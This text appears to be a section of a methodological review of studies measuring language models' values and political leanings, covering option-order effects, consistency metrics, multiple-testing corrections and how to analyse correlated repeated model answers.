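| Prefers candour but favours A | 36 | 24 | 60 of 80 | 0.004 |

Both columns of results are needed, because the total alone is not enough to tell the first model from the third, and Fisher's test alone is not enough to tell the second from the third. The last model shows that an order effect and a real preference can occur together. It chooses candour most of the time in both orders, so a significant test result is not enough reason to dismiss its answers.

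The test assumes independent runs, so it is misleading at temperature zero. At that setting, a model that leans very slightly towards A on an otherwise even question would produce the same table as one that ignores the content completely. With small samples, the test can miss a real order effect. If a model chooses candour in half of 40 runs, with 20 runs in each order, its candour answers must split at least 14 to 6 between the two orders before p falls below 0.05. A researcher who tests many items should also expect some false alarms.

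The same reasoning suggests that the even averages in the 2023 results had different causes. The smallest models put most of their probability on A in every order, like the first model in the table. Many of the larger base models already spread their probability almost evenly in a single order, which is closer to having no preference.

### Position lock in nine newer models

In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) looked for the same problem in models from five companies. They wrote 18 dilemmas that no rule or law settles. Eight are about trade-offs at work, such as candour against care, and ten about contrasts such as tradition against innovation. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times with the options in each order.

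Studies of this kind often use an index, which Won and colleagues call extremity, to measure how firmly a model chooses between two values. For each dilemma, researchers take the share of runs in which the model chose the first value, subtract 0.5, ignore the sign and double the result. They then average the results over all dilemmas. The index is 1 if the model makes the same choice in every run of a given dilemma, and 0 if it splits its choices evenly on every dilemma.

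The researchers also counted a dilemma as position-locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders. On a dilemma about fairness, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs of each order, so it chose each value half the time. Claude Fable 5 changed its letter when the options changed places and chose the same value in 93% of runs.

| Model | Extremity | Position-locked dilemmas (of 18) |
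|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.06 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.34 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.48 | 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.77 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.78 | 4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.79 | 3 |
| Grok 3 | 0.79 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.95 | 0 |

As Won and colleagues say, the correlation of −0.986 between the two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the two measures are not independent. A locked dilemma has a share close to 0.5 and adds almost nothing to extremity, so a model that is locked on half of the dilemmas can hardly have an extremity above 0.5, however firm it is on the rest. Almost any set of models that differ in how often they lock would show a strongly negative correlation.

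DeepSeek's individual results show that its extremity score was only 0.06 because it answered B in 95% of its runs. A model that had no preference and chose at random would score higher, about 0.13 on average, since forty tosses of a fair coin rarely give exactly 20 heads. A model that answers B 95% of the time in both orders stays closer to an even split between the two options, and would score about 0.05.

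Opus's extremity was 0.17 on the 11 locked dilemmas and 0.62 on the other seven, so its overall score of 0.34 describes neither set well.

Some dilemmas will look locked by chance. If a model has no preference, each letter has a 41.2% probability of being the more frequent one in 20 runs, and the probability of a tie is 17.6%. The probability that the same letter wins in both orders is 2 × 0.412² = 0.339, or about 6 dilemmas out of 18. Opus's 11 locked dilemmas are more than expected by chance (p ≈ 0.017), and DeepSeek's 18 are far more. Won and colleagues treat Sonnet's 9 as undetermined (p ≈ 0.12).

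They may be too cautious about Sonnet. The figure of 6 applies to a model with no preference on any of the 18 dilemmas, but Sonnet had an extremity of 0.87 on the nine that were not locked, so it must have had a strong preference on nearly all of those. It could have been indifferent on about ten dilemmas, and chance would make only three or four of them look locked. A separate exact test for each dilemma would be better than either calculation. The majority rule counts a dilemma as locked even if the model answers A 11 times out of 20 in both orders, for which Fisher's test gives p = 0.75. Won and colleagues agree that testing each dilemma this way would be an improvement, and it would need no new data.

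### The same models through other routes

The researchers had sent their prompts to the Claude models through Anthropic's command-line tool for subscribers, which adds its own instructions. They repeated the experiment through the API, which developers use to send prompts directly to a model. They then ran it again with reasoning mode on, which lets a model write out intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek V4 Flash returns nothing through its API if it has no room to reason, so there is no API result for it with reasoning mode off.

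| Model | Measure | First route | API | Reasoning allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Extremity | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Extremity | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Extremity | 0.06 | – | 0.63 |
| | Locked dilemmas | 18 | – | 4 |

These three models score low in the first column but do not answer neutrally in other settings. Won and colleagues argue that the low scores are not evidence of neutrality, because a locked answer doesn't depend on the model's values at all. They do not claim that the last column gives the models' true values.

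It is less clear that reasoning reduced the number of locked dilemmas. For Opus and Sonnet, extremity rose when the researchers moved from the command-line tool to the API, although reasoning was off in both. Even in the last condition, Opus reasoned in only 127 of its 720 runs. The further fall from seven locked dilemmas to four is also small for such a noisy measure. DeepSeek offers stronger evidence, but its two results also came through different client software. In a separate experiment with Claude Opus 5, raising the effort setting increased the share of runs with reasoning from zero to 22% and hardly affected the choices. But that model had at most one locked dilemma at any setting, so there was little room for the number to fall.

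The instructions that surround a prompt are another possible cause. When the researchers added a typical system prompt for an AI agent to the API requests, Opus's shares moved by 0.17 on average and Sonnet's by 0.13. Opus declined to choose in 85 of 720 runs without the system prompt and in none with it. But even with the system prompt, Opus did not answer as it had through the command-line tool, so these instructions can't fully explain the original result.

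Refusals can also be mistaken for a position lock. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly declined to choose, saying for instance that it could not reduce the matter to A or B. The researchers' software first searched such replies for a letter and recorded it as the answer, which made the dilemma look locked. They noticed the error because they had kept the full replies, and they changed the rule to count only replies that begin with A or B.

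Position lock keeps a model's share near 0.5, so it makes models look more neutral than they are but can't easily make two models appear to be on opposite sides. Won and colleagues therefore counted two models as disagreeing on a dilemma only when they favoured different values and both shares were more than 0.1 from 0.5. Grok 3 and GPT-5.5 still disagreed on ten of the 18 dilemmas.

These results are weak evidence about companies in general. Four of the nine models are Anthropic's, and the researchers used the command-line tool only for those, so an apparent difference between companies could come from how the models were accessed. Opus's shares moved by 0.31 on average between the tool and the API, which is as much as some pairs of different models differ. GPT-5.5's moved by only 0.008 between its original client and the API, but by about 0.25 when the researchers used a third program.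 The researchers also used few dilemmas, did not validate them as a measure of values, and asked them all in Korean in the main experiment. Because each swap changed both an option's letter and its position, the study can't show which of the two determined a locked model's answers.

### Reversing an agreement scale

Another benchmark, *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026), found almost no effect of order. It gave 17 models 354 statements from 15 questionnaires about authoritarianism, defined as submission to authority, aggression on its behalf and attachment to conventional norms. In the closed version, a model rates how much it agrees with each statement. The main result is the authoritarian response rate, the share of answers that agree with an authoritarian statement or disagree with an anti-authoritarian one.

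Rupprecht and colleagues had found that models prefer the last option in a list, so Einwiller and colleagues repeated the test with the options reversed. The rate rose by 0.03 on average, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.13. These figures appear to be proportions, so the average rise was three percentage points. The models' rates in the two orders correlated at 0.93.

For open answers, the reported average change was −0.03 and the correlation was 0.73. The prompt for these answers contains no list of options, but three other models rate each answer on the agreement scale, so the reversal presumably tested those models.

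Several differences in design, including the form of the answer, could explain why the closed answers were so much more stable than those of Opus or DeepSeek in the other study. In AuAu the model returns a number, and on some of the scales −4 means strong disagreement and 4 strong agreement. Reversing the list changes where −4 appears but presumably not what it means. In the forced choices, swapping the options changes the meaning of A and B. A preference for a particular letter therefore can't affect the answers in AuAu, and the 2023 experiments suggest that letters often influence answers more than position does. For the same reason, reversing the list would not reveal a model that always returned the same number.

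The questions also differ. Won and colleagues chose dilemmas in which both options are defensible, whereas many of the AuAu statements are blunt. One, for example, calls for law and order instead of more civil rights. A slight pull towards one position in the list of options matters most when a model is otherwise undecided, so the order should matter less when the model has a clear reaction to the statement.

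The remaining explanation is that averaging hides some of the effect. Eleven of the 15 questionnaires contain reverse-coded statements, for which agreement is the anti-authoritarian answer. Suppose half of the statements in a questionnaire are reverse-coded and a model always picks the first option. Its authoritarian response rate is 50% whether the list starts with strong disagreement or strong agreement, even though reversing the list changes every answer.

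This model's rate would change only on the four questionnaires without reverse-coded statements, where it would jump from 0% to 100%. Averaged over all 15, its rate would change by 4/15, or 27 percentage points. An average change of 3 points therefore rules out the possibility that most of the models always chose the same position. But the upper end of the interval, 13 points, is about the change we would see if all the models chose by position on half of the statements. Shifts in models that prefer the first option could also cancel out shifts in models that prefer the last, although the high correlation makes large shifts of this kind less likely.

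Comparing a model's score with uniform guessing has a similar weakness. A model that picked options at random would have an authoritarian response rate of 44.7% in the closed test. Some models scored around 18% and others above 50%. A rate near 45% could come from guessing, or from firm agreement with some authoritarian statements and firm disagreement with others. Repeated answers to the same statement can help distinguish these, because a model that was guessing would keep changing its answer.

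The two studies may also conflict less than their headline results suggest. Six of the nine models in the forced-choice study were locked on no more than four dilemmas, fewer than chance would produce in a model with no preferences. Claude Haiku 4.5, the only model in both studies, was locked on one. The severe cases came through a subscriber tool and a client that left the model little room to reason. Einwiller and colleagues used neither, running 11 of their models on their own computers and reaching the other six through APIs. They could find out how much of the difference is due to averaging by comparing each model's ratings of each statement under the two orders, using the ratings in place of the two choices in Fisher's table.

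## Political questionnaires tested one statement at a time

The average score on a questionnaire can stay the same even when many of the individual answers change. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, avoided this problem by testing political statements one at a time. They kept a model's stance on a statement only if it stayed the same under repeated sampling, rewording and a change in the order of the options. They then looked at which way the remaining stances leaned.

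The 239 statements come from voting advice applications, websites that compare a voter's opinions with those of political parties. They cover elections in seven European countries between 2021 and 2023. For example, one Hungarian statement is that the voting age should be 16, and a German one is that taxes on air traffic should increase. In most of the countries the parties had answered the statements, so the researchers could compare a model's answers with those of real parties rather than rely on a questionnaire designer's view of what counts as left or right.

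### Seventy-two prompts for each statement

Each statement has six versions: the original, three paraphrases, a negation and an opposite. If the original is that the state should raise taxes on air traffic, the negation is that it should not raise them, and the opposite is that it should lower them. The researchers combined every version with six instructions. Some, for example, ask whether the model agrees or disagrees, and others ask whether the proposal is "beneficial" or "harmful". They also used each instruction with its two labels swapped, which made 72 prompts per statement. They sampled 30 answers to each prompt, for a total of over 500,000 answers from every model.

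For a given instruction, a statement had to pass five tests:

- One stance is clearly more frequent than the other in the 30 answers.
- The paraphrases produce the same stance.
- The negation produces the reverse stance.
- The opposite also produces the reverse stance.
- Swapping the labels does not change the stance.

The sampling test uses a bootstrap. The software draws 30 answers at random from the 30 it has, with repeats allowed, and records the share that agree. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the shares form a confidence interval. Ceron and colleagues counted a stance as reliable only if both 0.45 and 0.55 lay outside this interval, which they call more conservative than checking for 0.5 alone. With 30 usable answers, the stricter rule only raises the number needed on the same side from 21 to about 22. A model equally likely to agree or disagree would reach 22 on either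 side about 1.6% of the time.

It would almost never pass all five tests. Besides the 30 answers being lopsided, the majorities for six other prompts would have to fall the right way, which has a probability of at most 1 in 64. The combined probability is about 1 in 4,000, so we would expect far less than one such statement among the 239.

The combination also detects systematic habits. A model that agrees with everything passes the sampling, paraphrase and label tests but fails the negation and opposite tests. However, the opposite test can also reject a coherent answer, because someone who wants to leave the air traffic tax as it is will disagree with both raising and lowering it.

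### Larger models were more reliable

Ceron and colleagues tested six models, all now old. The table shows how often a model took the same stance on the original statement under all six instructions. The other columns use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between two sets of answers beyond chance. Kappa should be close to 1 for paraphrases and strongly negative for negations and opposites. For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements and their variants.

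| Respondent | Parameters (billions) | Same stance under all instructions | Kappa, paraphrases | Kappa, negations | Kappa, opposites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 57.3% | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 | 35.9% | 0.52 | −0.11 | −0.17 |
| Flan-T5 XXL | 11 | 66.9% | 0.66 | −0.27 | −0.33 |
| Llama 2 13B | 13 | 51.8% | 0.63 | −0.36 | −0.23 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20 (researchers' figure) | 82.8% | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
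| Llama 2 70B | 70 | 74.8% | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| Students | – | – | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |

The three Llama 2 models make the cleanest comparison because they belong to one family, and their reliability rises with size on nearly every measure. The largest, Llama 2 70B, did as well as the students on paraphrases but much worse on negations, so testing only paraphrases would have made it seem as reliable as a person. The two smallest models in the table did no better than random answers on negations and opposites.

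To see which way the reliable answers leaned, the researchers compared them with the answers of left, centre and right-wing parties. Left and centre parties had agreed with the statements more often than right-wing ones, so a model that agreed with everything would have looked left-wing. The researchers therefore analysed agreements and disagreements separately, and the models were closest to left-wing parties in both. Llama 2 70B's reliable disagreements matched left-wing parties' answers about twice as often as centre parties' and four times as often as right-wing parties'.

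The results for individual policy areas were more mixed. The medium and large models favoured an expanded welfare state, a liberal society and environmental protection, but Llama 2 13B and the two largest models also favoured law and order, which is usually a right-wing cause. The models generally took no clear side on restricting migration. The two smallest models gave too few reliable answers in most areas to show a stance. Ceron and colleagues conclude that only models with at least 20 billion parameters can reliably be called left-leaning, and that even those lack a consistent political worldview.

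### What the filter leaves out

Ceron and colleagues mainly describe filtering as reducing variability. In every model except GPT-3.5, the policy scores varied less between instructions when they were based only on statements that had passed all the tests. The researchers take this as a sign that the filter makes the results more valid.

Part of that fall comes from the formula for a policy score, which divides by all the statements in the area, including those that failed the filter, so dropping statements pulls the score towards zero. If the filter halved every score, it would also halve the differences in score between instructions. For the same reason, a moderate score can mean either that a model has a moderate leaning or that few of its answers passed the filter.

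The statements that remain after filtering may also not represent the whole questionnaire. For example, a questionnaire might have 20 statements on the environment and 20 on migration. Suppose a model takes a reliable left-wing stance on 18 of the environmental statements, but has only four reliable stances on migration, two on each side. After filtering, 20 of its 22 stances are left-wing, or 91%. If the 18 undecided statements are included and counted as evenly split, the share falls to about 73%. The higher figure mostly reflects the model's views on the environment, which account for 18 of the 22 remaining statements. This matters for the real data because some topics have few statements. Only 16 of the 239 concern migration policy, and 19 concern law and order.

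Filtering by significance also makes the remaining leanings look stronger than they are. If a model agrees with a statement 65% of the time, it has about a 22% chance of giving the 22 matching answers required to pass the filter. When it does, its observed rate is at least 73%, so the researcher overestimates its leaning. Researchers can avoid both problems by publishing the unfiltered average, with its interval, next to the number of statements that passed the filter in each policy area.

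### Two 2024 studies that seem to disagree

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass at temperature zero. The test offers four answers, none of them neutral. When the researchers listed these answers without requiring a choice, four models never picked one, and the model that chose most often still made no choice on about a quarter of the propositions. In a sample of 100 replies that chose no answer, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion in 95% and argued both sides in 63%.

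Most earlier studies had added an instruction to choose an option. Röttger and colleagues tried four such instructions. In the harshest, they told the model that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it did not pick an option. The GPT-4 models still almost never chose one, while Mistral 7B always did.

The researchers then tested Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which had complied most often, with ten wordings of the question, such as "your view" instead of "your opinion". Mistral switched between agreeing and disagreeing, depending on the wording, on 14 of the 62 propositions, and GPT-3.5 did so on 23. Both models' overall positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test, but stayed in the left-libertarian quarter.

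When the researchers instead asked for a blog post or opinion piece with a clear stance, many answers changed again. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 propositions in multiple choice but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model changed from disagreement to agreement on any proposition. Random instability would have produced changes in both directions, so the format must shift the answers in one direction.

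In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) reached a more favourable conclusion. They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics, from Thanksgiving to euthanasia, in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They tested GPT-4o and models with at least 34 billion parameters, including Llama 3 70B. The models were fairly consistent across paraphrases, related questions on a topic, translations, and multiple-choice and open answers. On paraphrases and related questions, they were at least as consistent as the human participants. This comparison somewhat favours the models, because people could only answer yes or no, while the researchers read the models' answers as probabilities.

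The use of probabilities also explains part of the disagreement with Röttger and colleagues. Moore and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options under each wording. For two distributions P and Q with average M, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

D(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They find the distribution that is closest to all the wordings together, then average the distances from it. With two options, the result ranges from 0 to about 0.46. This maximum matches the square root of the divergence in natural logarithms, which the following examples use.

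| Probability of "yes" under two wordings | Contradiction at temperature zero? | Average distance (maximum 0.46) |
|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | Yes | 0.01 |
| 95% and 55% | No | 0.18 |
| 95% and 5% | Yes | 0.38 |

A model that is almost undecided can contradict itself at every change of wording and still be rated very consistent by Moore and colleagues' measure. A model can also lose most of its confidence without ever contradicting itself.

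Röttger and colleagues also count a proposition as contradictory if even one of ten wordings produces a different answer. If each wording had an independent 5% chance of doing so, about 40% of propositions would count as contradictory, even though 95% of answers would match the model's usual one. Moore and colleagues note that their measure becomes marginal when nine of ten answers agree.

Steady indecision may also explain one of the study's more surprising results, that base models were generally more consistent than models with further training. Llama 3's base version had an average inconsistency of 0.12 across related questions, compared with 0.19 for the chat version and 0.29 for people. A model that always gives 50% to each option has zero inconsistency even though it has no opinion, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that base models spread their probability almost evenly whatever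 the question.

The measures can't explain everything, however. Near-ties do not account for the changes in one direction between multiple-choice and free-text answers. The tasks and models also differed. Röttger and colleagues asked for the model's opinion, while Moore and colleagues asked for arguments about the question and had Llama 3 judge which side the arguments favoured. Moore and colleagues did not test the effect of model size, but they suggest that larger models may have overcome some of the earlier problems, and the paraphrase results for the Llama 2 family support this. Scoring the same answers by both methods would be the most direct way to separate the explanations.

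Moore and colleagues also found that chat models were less consistent on controversial topics. Llama 3, for example, was consistent on women's rights but close to the maximum inconsistency on euthanasia. A filter like the one Ceron and colleagues used is therefore likely to remove many of the questions people disagree about most.

Later research suggests that the general direction of a model's answers is more stable than its individual stances. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites Rozado's finding that models' political leanings keep the same direction across questionnaires. The researchers still describe their own results only as positions on the Political Compass, in line with Röttger and colleagues' advice to limit claims to the setting tested.

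### Testing 200 statements at once

Testing statements separately also produces false positives. A 5% significance test wrongly rejects a true null hypothesis up to 5% of the time. If a researcher tests 200 statements and the model has no leaning on any of them, about ten will look significant by chance. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is over 99.99%.

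The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value must be at most 0.01 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict but also keeps the probability of any false alarm at or below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold.

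The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. It compares the smallest of five p-values with 0.05 × 1/5, the next with 0.05 × 2/5 and so on. The researcher finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and accepts it along with all the smaller ones. Here are both methods applied to five invented p-values:

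| p-value | Below 0.05? | Holm threshold | Significant (Holm) | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant (Benjamini–Hochberg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | Yes | 0.0100 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.011 | Yes | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.020 | Yes | 0.0167 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.045 | Yes | 0.0250 | No | 0.04 | No |
| 0.300 | No | 0.0500 | No | 0.05 | No |

Four results are significant without a correction, three with Benjamini–Hochberg, two with Holm and one with Bonferroni. Holm makes more sense if a single false claim would do serious harm, such as a claim that a model opposes a particular group's rights. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search through hundreds of statements, where a few false findings among many are tolerable. Its guarantee requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a certain way, while Holm's holds however the tests are related.

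Ceron and colleagues mention no such correction. Their study had less need of one than most, because a model that answered at random would rarely pass all five of their tests. In a study that only repeats one prompt, a correction removes some false positives caused by random sampling but can't detect answers that depend on the prompt's wording.

### Two hundred and fifty-two ways to run one study

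These corrections cover only the tests that a researcher reports. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) measured how much the result can depend on decisions made before any test. He studied silicon samples, which are answers that a model generates to stand in for those of human respondents. Researchers who generate these samples face many of the same choices as researchers who study a model's own values.

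He started with 85 people who had completed two questionnaires, one about whether the world is just and the other about gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. He then had nine models simulate these people's answers, varying the temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of personal information in the prompt, and whether the model saw the items together or separately. This produced 252 configurations, each of which a researcher could plausibly have chosen.

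In the human data, the two questionnaires correlated at 0.26. In the simulated samples, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. The closest estimate, 0.24, came from GPT-3.5 at temperature 1 with extensive personal information and items presented separately. Changing only the temperature gave −0.18 at 1.5 and 0.00 at 0.5. An analyst who tried several settings could have reported a strong positive relationship, a negative one or none.

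With 85 respondents, some spread in the correlations is inevitable, and the human figure is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. But if all the configurations had the same true correlation, samples of this size would produce a standard deviation of only about 0.10. The standard deviation among the 31 usable configurations at temperature zero was 0.37. Random sampling of the answers cannot explain much of that spread, so most of it must come from the analyst's other choices.

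Configurations that did well in one respect often did poorly in another. For example, those that ranked people more accurately on the just-world questionnaire tended to estimate the correlation between the questionnaires less accurately. A researcher therefore can't calibrate a prompt on one result and assume it will work for the next. Cummins also reanalysed a well-known published study with 66 alternative configurations, and the correlation between its human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

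Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing among such results after seeing them. Before collecting data, they publish a dated plan that fixes the model versions, wordings, settings, number of runs, treatment of refusals, statistical tests and correction for multiple testing. The plan can also include rules for decisions that depend on early results. For example, Ceron and colleagues selected six of 14 instructions after a pilot, mostly because those produced the most usable answers. A plan could have stated this sensible rule beforehand.

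However, an arbitrary choice is still arbitrary when it is preregistered. A preregistered study with one configuration covers only one of Cummins's 252. Registering a range of reasonable configurations and publishing all the results is more informative. Preregistration is also easier to evade with language models than with human participants, because a researcher can privately run the whole study in an afternoon and write the plan the next day. It would be harder to cheat if the plan named a model before its release or left the choice of statements to someone else.

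## Repeated answers that are not independent

Preregistering the number of runs doesn't help if the analysis counts each run as a new participant. Two studies from outside value research, one on reviewing medical abstracts and one on market research, show how large the resulting error can be and how to correct it. In both, as in most value studies, models answered a limited set of prompts many times.

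### One reviewer, 225,000 decisions

von Wedel, Schmitt and colleagues (2024), in *Affiliation Bias in Peer Review of Abstracts by a Large Language Model*, studied whether GPT-3.5 favours abstracts from prestigious universities. They attached each of 30 medical abstracts to 30 universities, ten of which ChatGPT had named as top-tier, ten as mid-tier and ten as low-tier. GPT-3.5 then decided 250 times whether to accept each of the 900 combinations. It accepted 38.4% of the abstracts with a top-tier university, 37.5% with a mid-tier one and 36.7% with a low-tier one.

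The original analysis treated all 225,000 decisions as independent. With 75,000 decisions per tier, a difference of less than one percentage point was highly statistically significant. In *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data with a method that allows for correlation between repeated answers. The odds ratios in the table are the odds of acceptance in one tier divided by the odds in the mid tier, so a value of 1 means no difference.

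| Tier, compared with mid-tier | Odds ratio, decisions treated as independent | p | Odds ratio, allowing for correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06) | below 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22) | 0.27 |
| Low | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99) | 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07) | 0.36 |

Neither difference remained significant. Gallo and colleagues compare the original analysis to asking the same question 250 times of one person who forgets each answer, then counting the answers as if 250 people had given them. Members of the original team had suggested in a published reply that a model's complexity and randomness might make its repeated answers independent samples. Whether they are right depends on what the study is supposed to show.

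### What repeated answers are worth

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variance in the answers that comes from differences between prompts. Suppose a model answers yes 90% of the time to half of the prompts and 10% of the time to the other half. Overall, it says yes half the time, so a single answer, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Repeated answers to any one prompt have a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from differences between the prompts, so the ICC is 0.16/0.25 = 0.64.

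The ICC is also the correlation between two answers to the same question, when one picks the question at random. If each answer has variance σ² and two answers to the same question correlate at ρ, the sum of m answers to it has the variance

mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ²

The first term adds up the variances of the individual answers. The second adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the mean:

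(σ²/m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If m answers were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/m, where σ² is the variance of a single answer. When each pair of answers has correlation ρ, that variance is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of models' cultural values, credits the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It was used for human surveys long before language models existed. The effective sample size is the number of answers divided by the design effect.

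Imagine a questionnaire with 40 questions and 50 runs of each, with the ICC of 0.69 that Gallo and colleagues found. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.69 = 34.8, so the 2,000 answers are worth about 57 independent ones. More runs would add almost nothing:

| Runs per question | Answers to 40 questions | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 200 | 53 |
| 10 | 400 | 55 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 57 |
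| 1,000 | 40,000 | 58 |

However many runs the researcher adds, each question is never worth more than 1/ρ independent answers, or 1.45 here. The 250 runs in the abstracts study had already reached that limit. The design effect was about 173, so the 225,000 decisions were worth about 1,300 independent ones.

These figures may be slightly too pessimistic. Gallo and colleagues calculated the ICC from a logistic model, which normally gives it on the log-odds scale. The formula for a percentage requires the correlation between the yes/no decisions themselves, which would be closer to 0.5. With that value, 250 runs would still carry only about as much information as two independent decisions.

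The ICC varies a lot between studies. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examined when models name individual people in their answers, reports an ICC of 0.258, so its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts gave about as much information as 407 independent answers. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Gemini models, the ICC was 0.171, and 8,830 answers were equivalent to about 1,716 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports much higher ICCs, from 0.50 to 0.93, for models that rated each item ten times. The ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings.

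Researchers shouldn't apply one study's ICC to another, because it depends on the questions as well as the model. If the model in the example above answered every question yes 50% of the time, the ICC would be zero and 50 runs would count as 50 independent answers. A set that mixes questions whose answer is obviously yes with questions whose answer is obviously no will have a high ICC even if the model is quite erratic on each of them. Lin recommends always reporting the ICC with the number of groups.

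Allowing for correlation doesn't always overturn a result. The Gemini audit's confidence intervals were about 2.3 times too narrow, but all its main effects kept their direction. The difference between model generations also remained highly significant when the researchers compared them prompt by prompt. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of whether models adopt the ideology in a prompt, the large effects of framing and ideology remained after the correction, but several small effects of race and age did not. The abstracts study was vulnerable because the difference it reported was small.

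### A mixed model for the abstracts

Gallo and colleagues used a mixed-effects logistic regression, usually called a mixed model. Its equation for the probability P of accepting an abstract is essentially

log(P / (1 − P)) = baseline + tier + abstract + university

The tier effect is fixed, meaning the analysis estimates one number for each tier. The effects of abstracts and universities are random. The analysis assumes that the 30 abstracts come from a larger population whose effects are normally distributed around zero, and it estimates the spread of those effects. It does the same for universities. If universities within a tier differ considerably, ten of them give only a rough estimate of the tier's average, however many runs each has.

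Using the design effect alone would overstate the standard error here. If the 225,000 decisions were independent, the 0.9-point difference between the top and mid tiers would have a standard error of about 0.25 points. Multiplying by √173, or about 13, raises this to 3.3 points. But the mixed model's p-value of 0.27 for the same difference implies a standard error of only about 0.8 points.

The mixed model is more precise because the design is crossed: every abstract appeared with every university. A strong abstract raises the acceptance rates of all three tiers equally, so its effect cancels in comparisons between tiers. The simple design effect treats differences between abstracts as noise in those comparisons. *Who Gets Named* makes the same point about its four models, which all answered the same prompts. Widening the intervals for comparisons between models would have been a correction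 in the wrong direction, so the researchers compared the models within each prompt.

Crossing also makes the null result more informative than Gallo and colleagues' power calculation suggests. They calculated that, after allowing for correlation, the study had only a 33% chance of detecting a five-point difference between tiers. But they used a method for trials with unrelated groups, treating each tier's 300 combinations as a separate group and ignoring that the tiers share the same abstracts. With a standard error of 0.8 points, the study would almost certainly have detected a five-point difference. The 95% interval for the top tier's advantage runs from roughly −0.7 to 2.5 points, so the data are compatible with no bias or a bias of one or two points, but not with a bias of five.

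A rougher method, which needs no special software, is to average all 7,500 decisions for each university and then compare the ten averages in one tier with the ten in another using an ordinary t-test. This makes the university the unit of replication, which is right for a claim about tiers because tiers differ only in which universities they contain. To narrow the interval further, the researcher would need more universities in each tier. More runs would hardly help, and more abstracts would help only to the extent that universities' advantages vary from one abstract to the next.

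### When repeated runs are independent after all

Suppose a journal plans to use GPT-3.5 with one fixed prompt and wants to know how often the model would accept a particular abstract. If each run starts a fresh conversation, 250 runs give 250 independent observations. Lin describes fresh runs with the same prompt and settings as conditionally independent draws from the model's distribution of answers. "Conditionally" means that, once the prompt is fixed, knowing one answer doesn't help to predict the next. The correlation that the ICC measures arises only when the prompt could have been different.

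The same is true of the full study. If the claim is only that GPT-3.5 accepted these 30 abstracts slightly more often with these ten universities than with the other ten, the original p-value is a little too large rather than too small, because it counts differences between prompts as random variation. For that narrow claim, the authors' reply to their critics is correct. But they presented the result as evidence of affiliation bias, and readers will take that to mean that the model would also favour other prestigious universities, and would do so with other abstracts.

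For k questions with m runs each, the variance of the overall mean is

- σ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/(km), if the questions are a sample from many that the researcher could have asked
- σ²(1 − ρ)/(km), if the claim concerns only those questions

With 40 questions, 50 runs and an ICC of 0.69, the same 2,000 answers are equivalent to 57 independent ones for the broad claim and about 6,450 for the narrow one. *GYROval* cites Abadie and colleagues for the general rule that whether an analysis should group its observations depends on how the researchers sampled the prompts and assigned the conditions, not on correlation alone. Psychologists use the term "fixed-effect fallacy" for the error of treating a sample of test materials as the only ones of interest, and *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) applies the idea to prompts.

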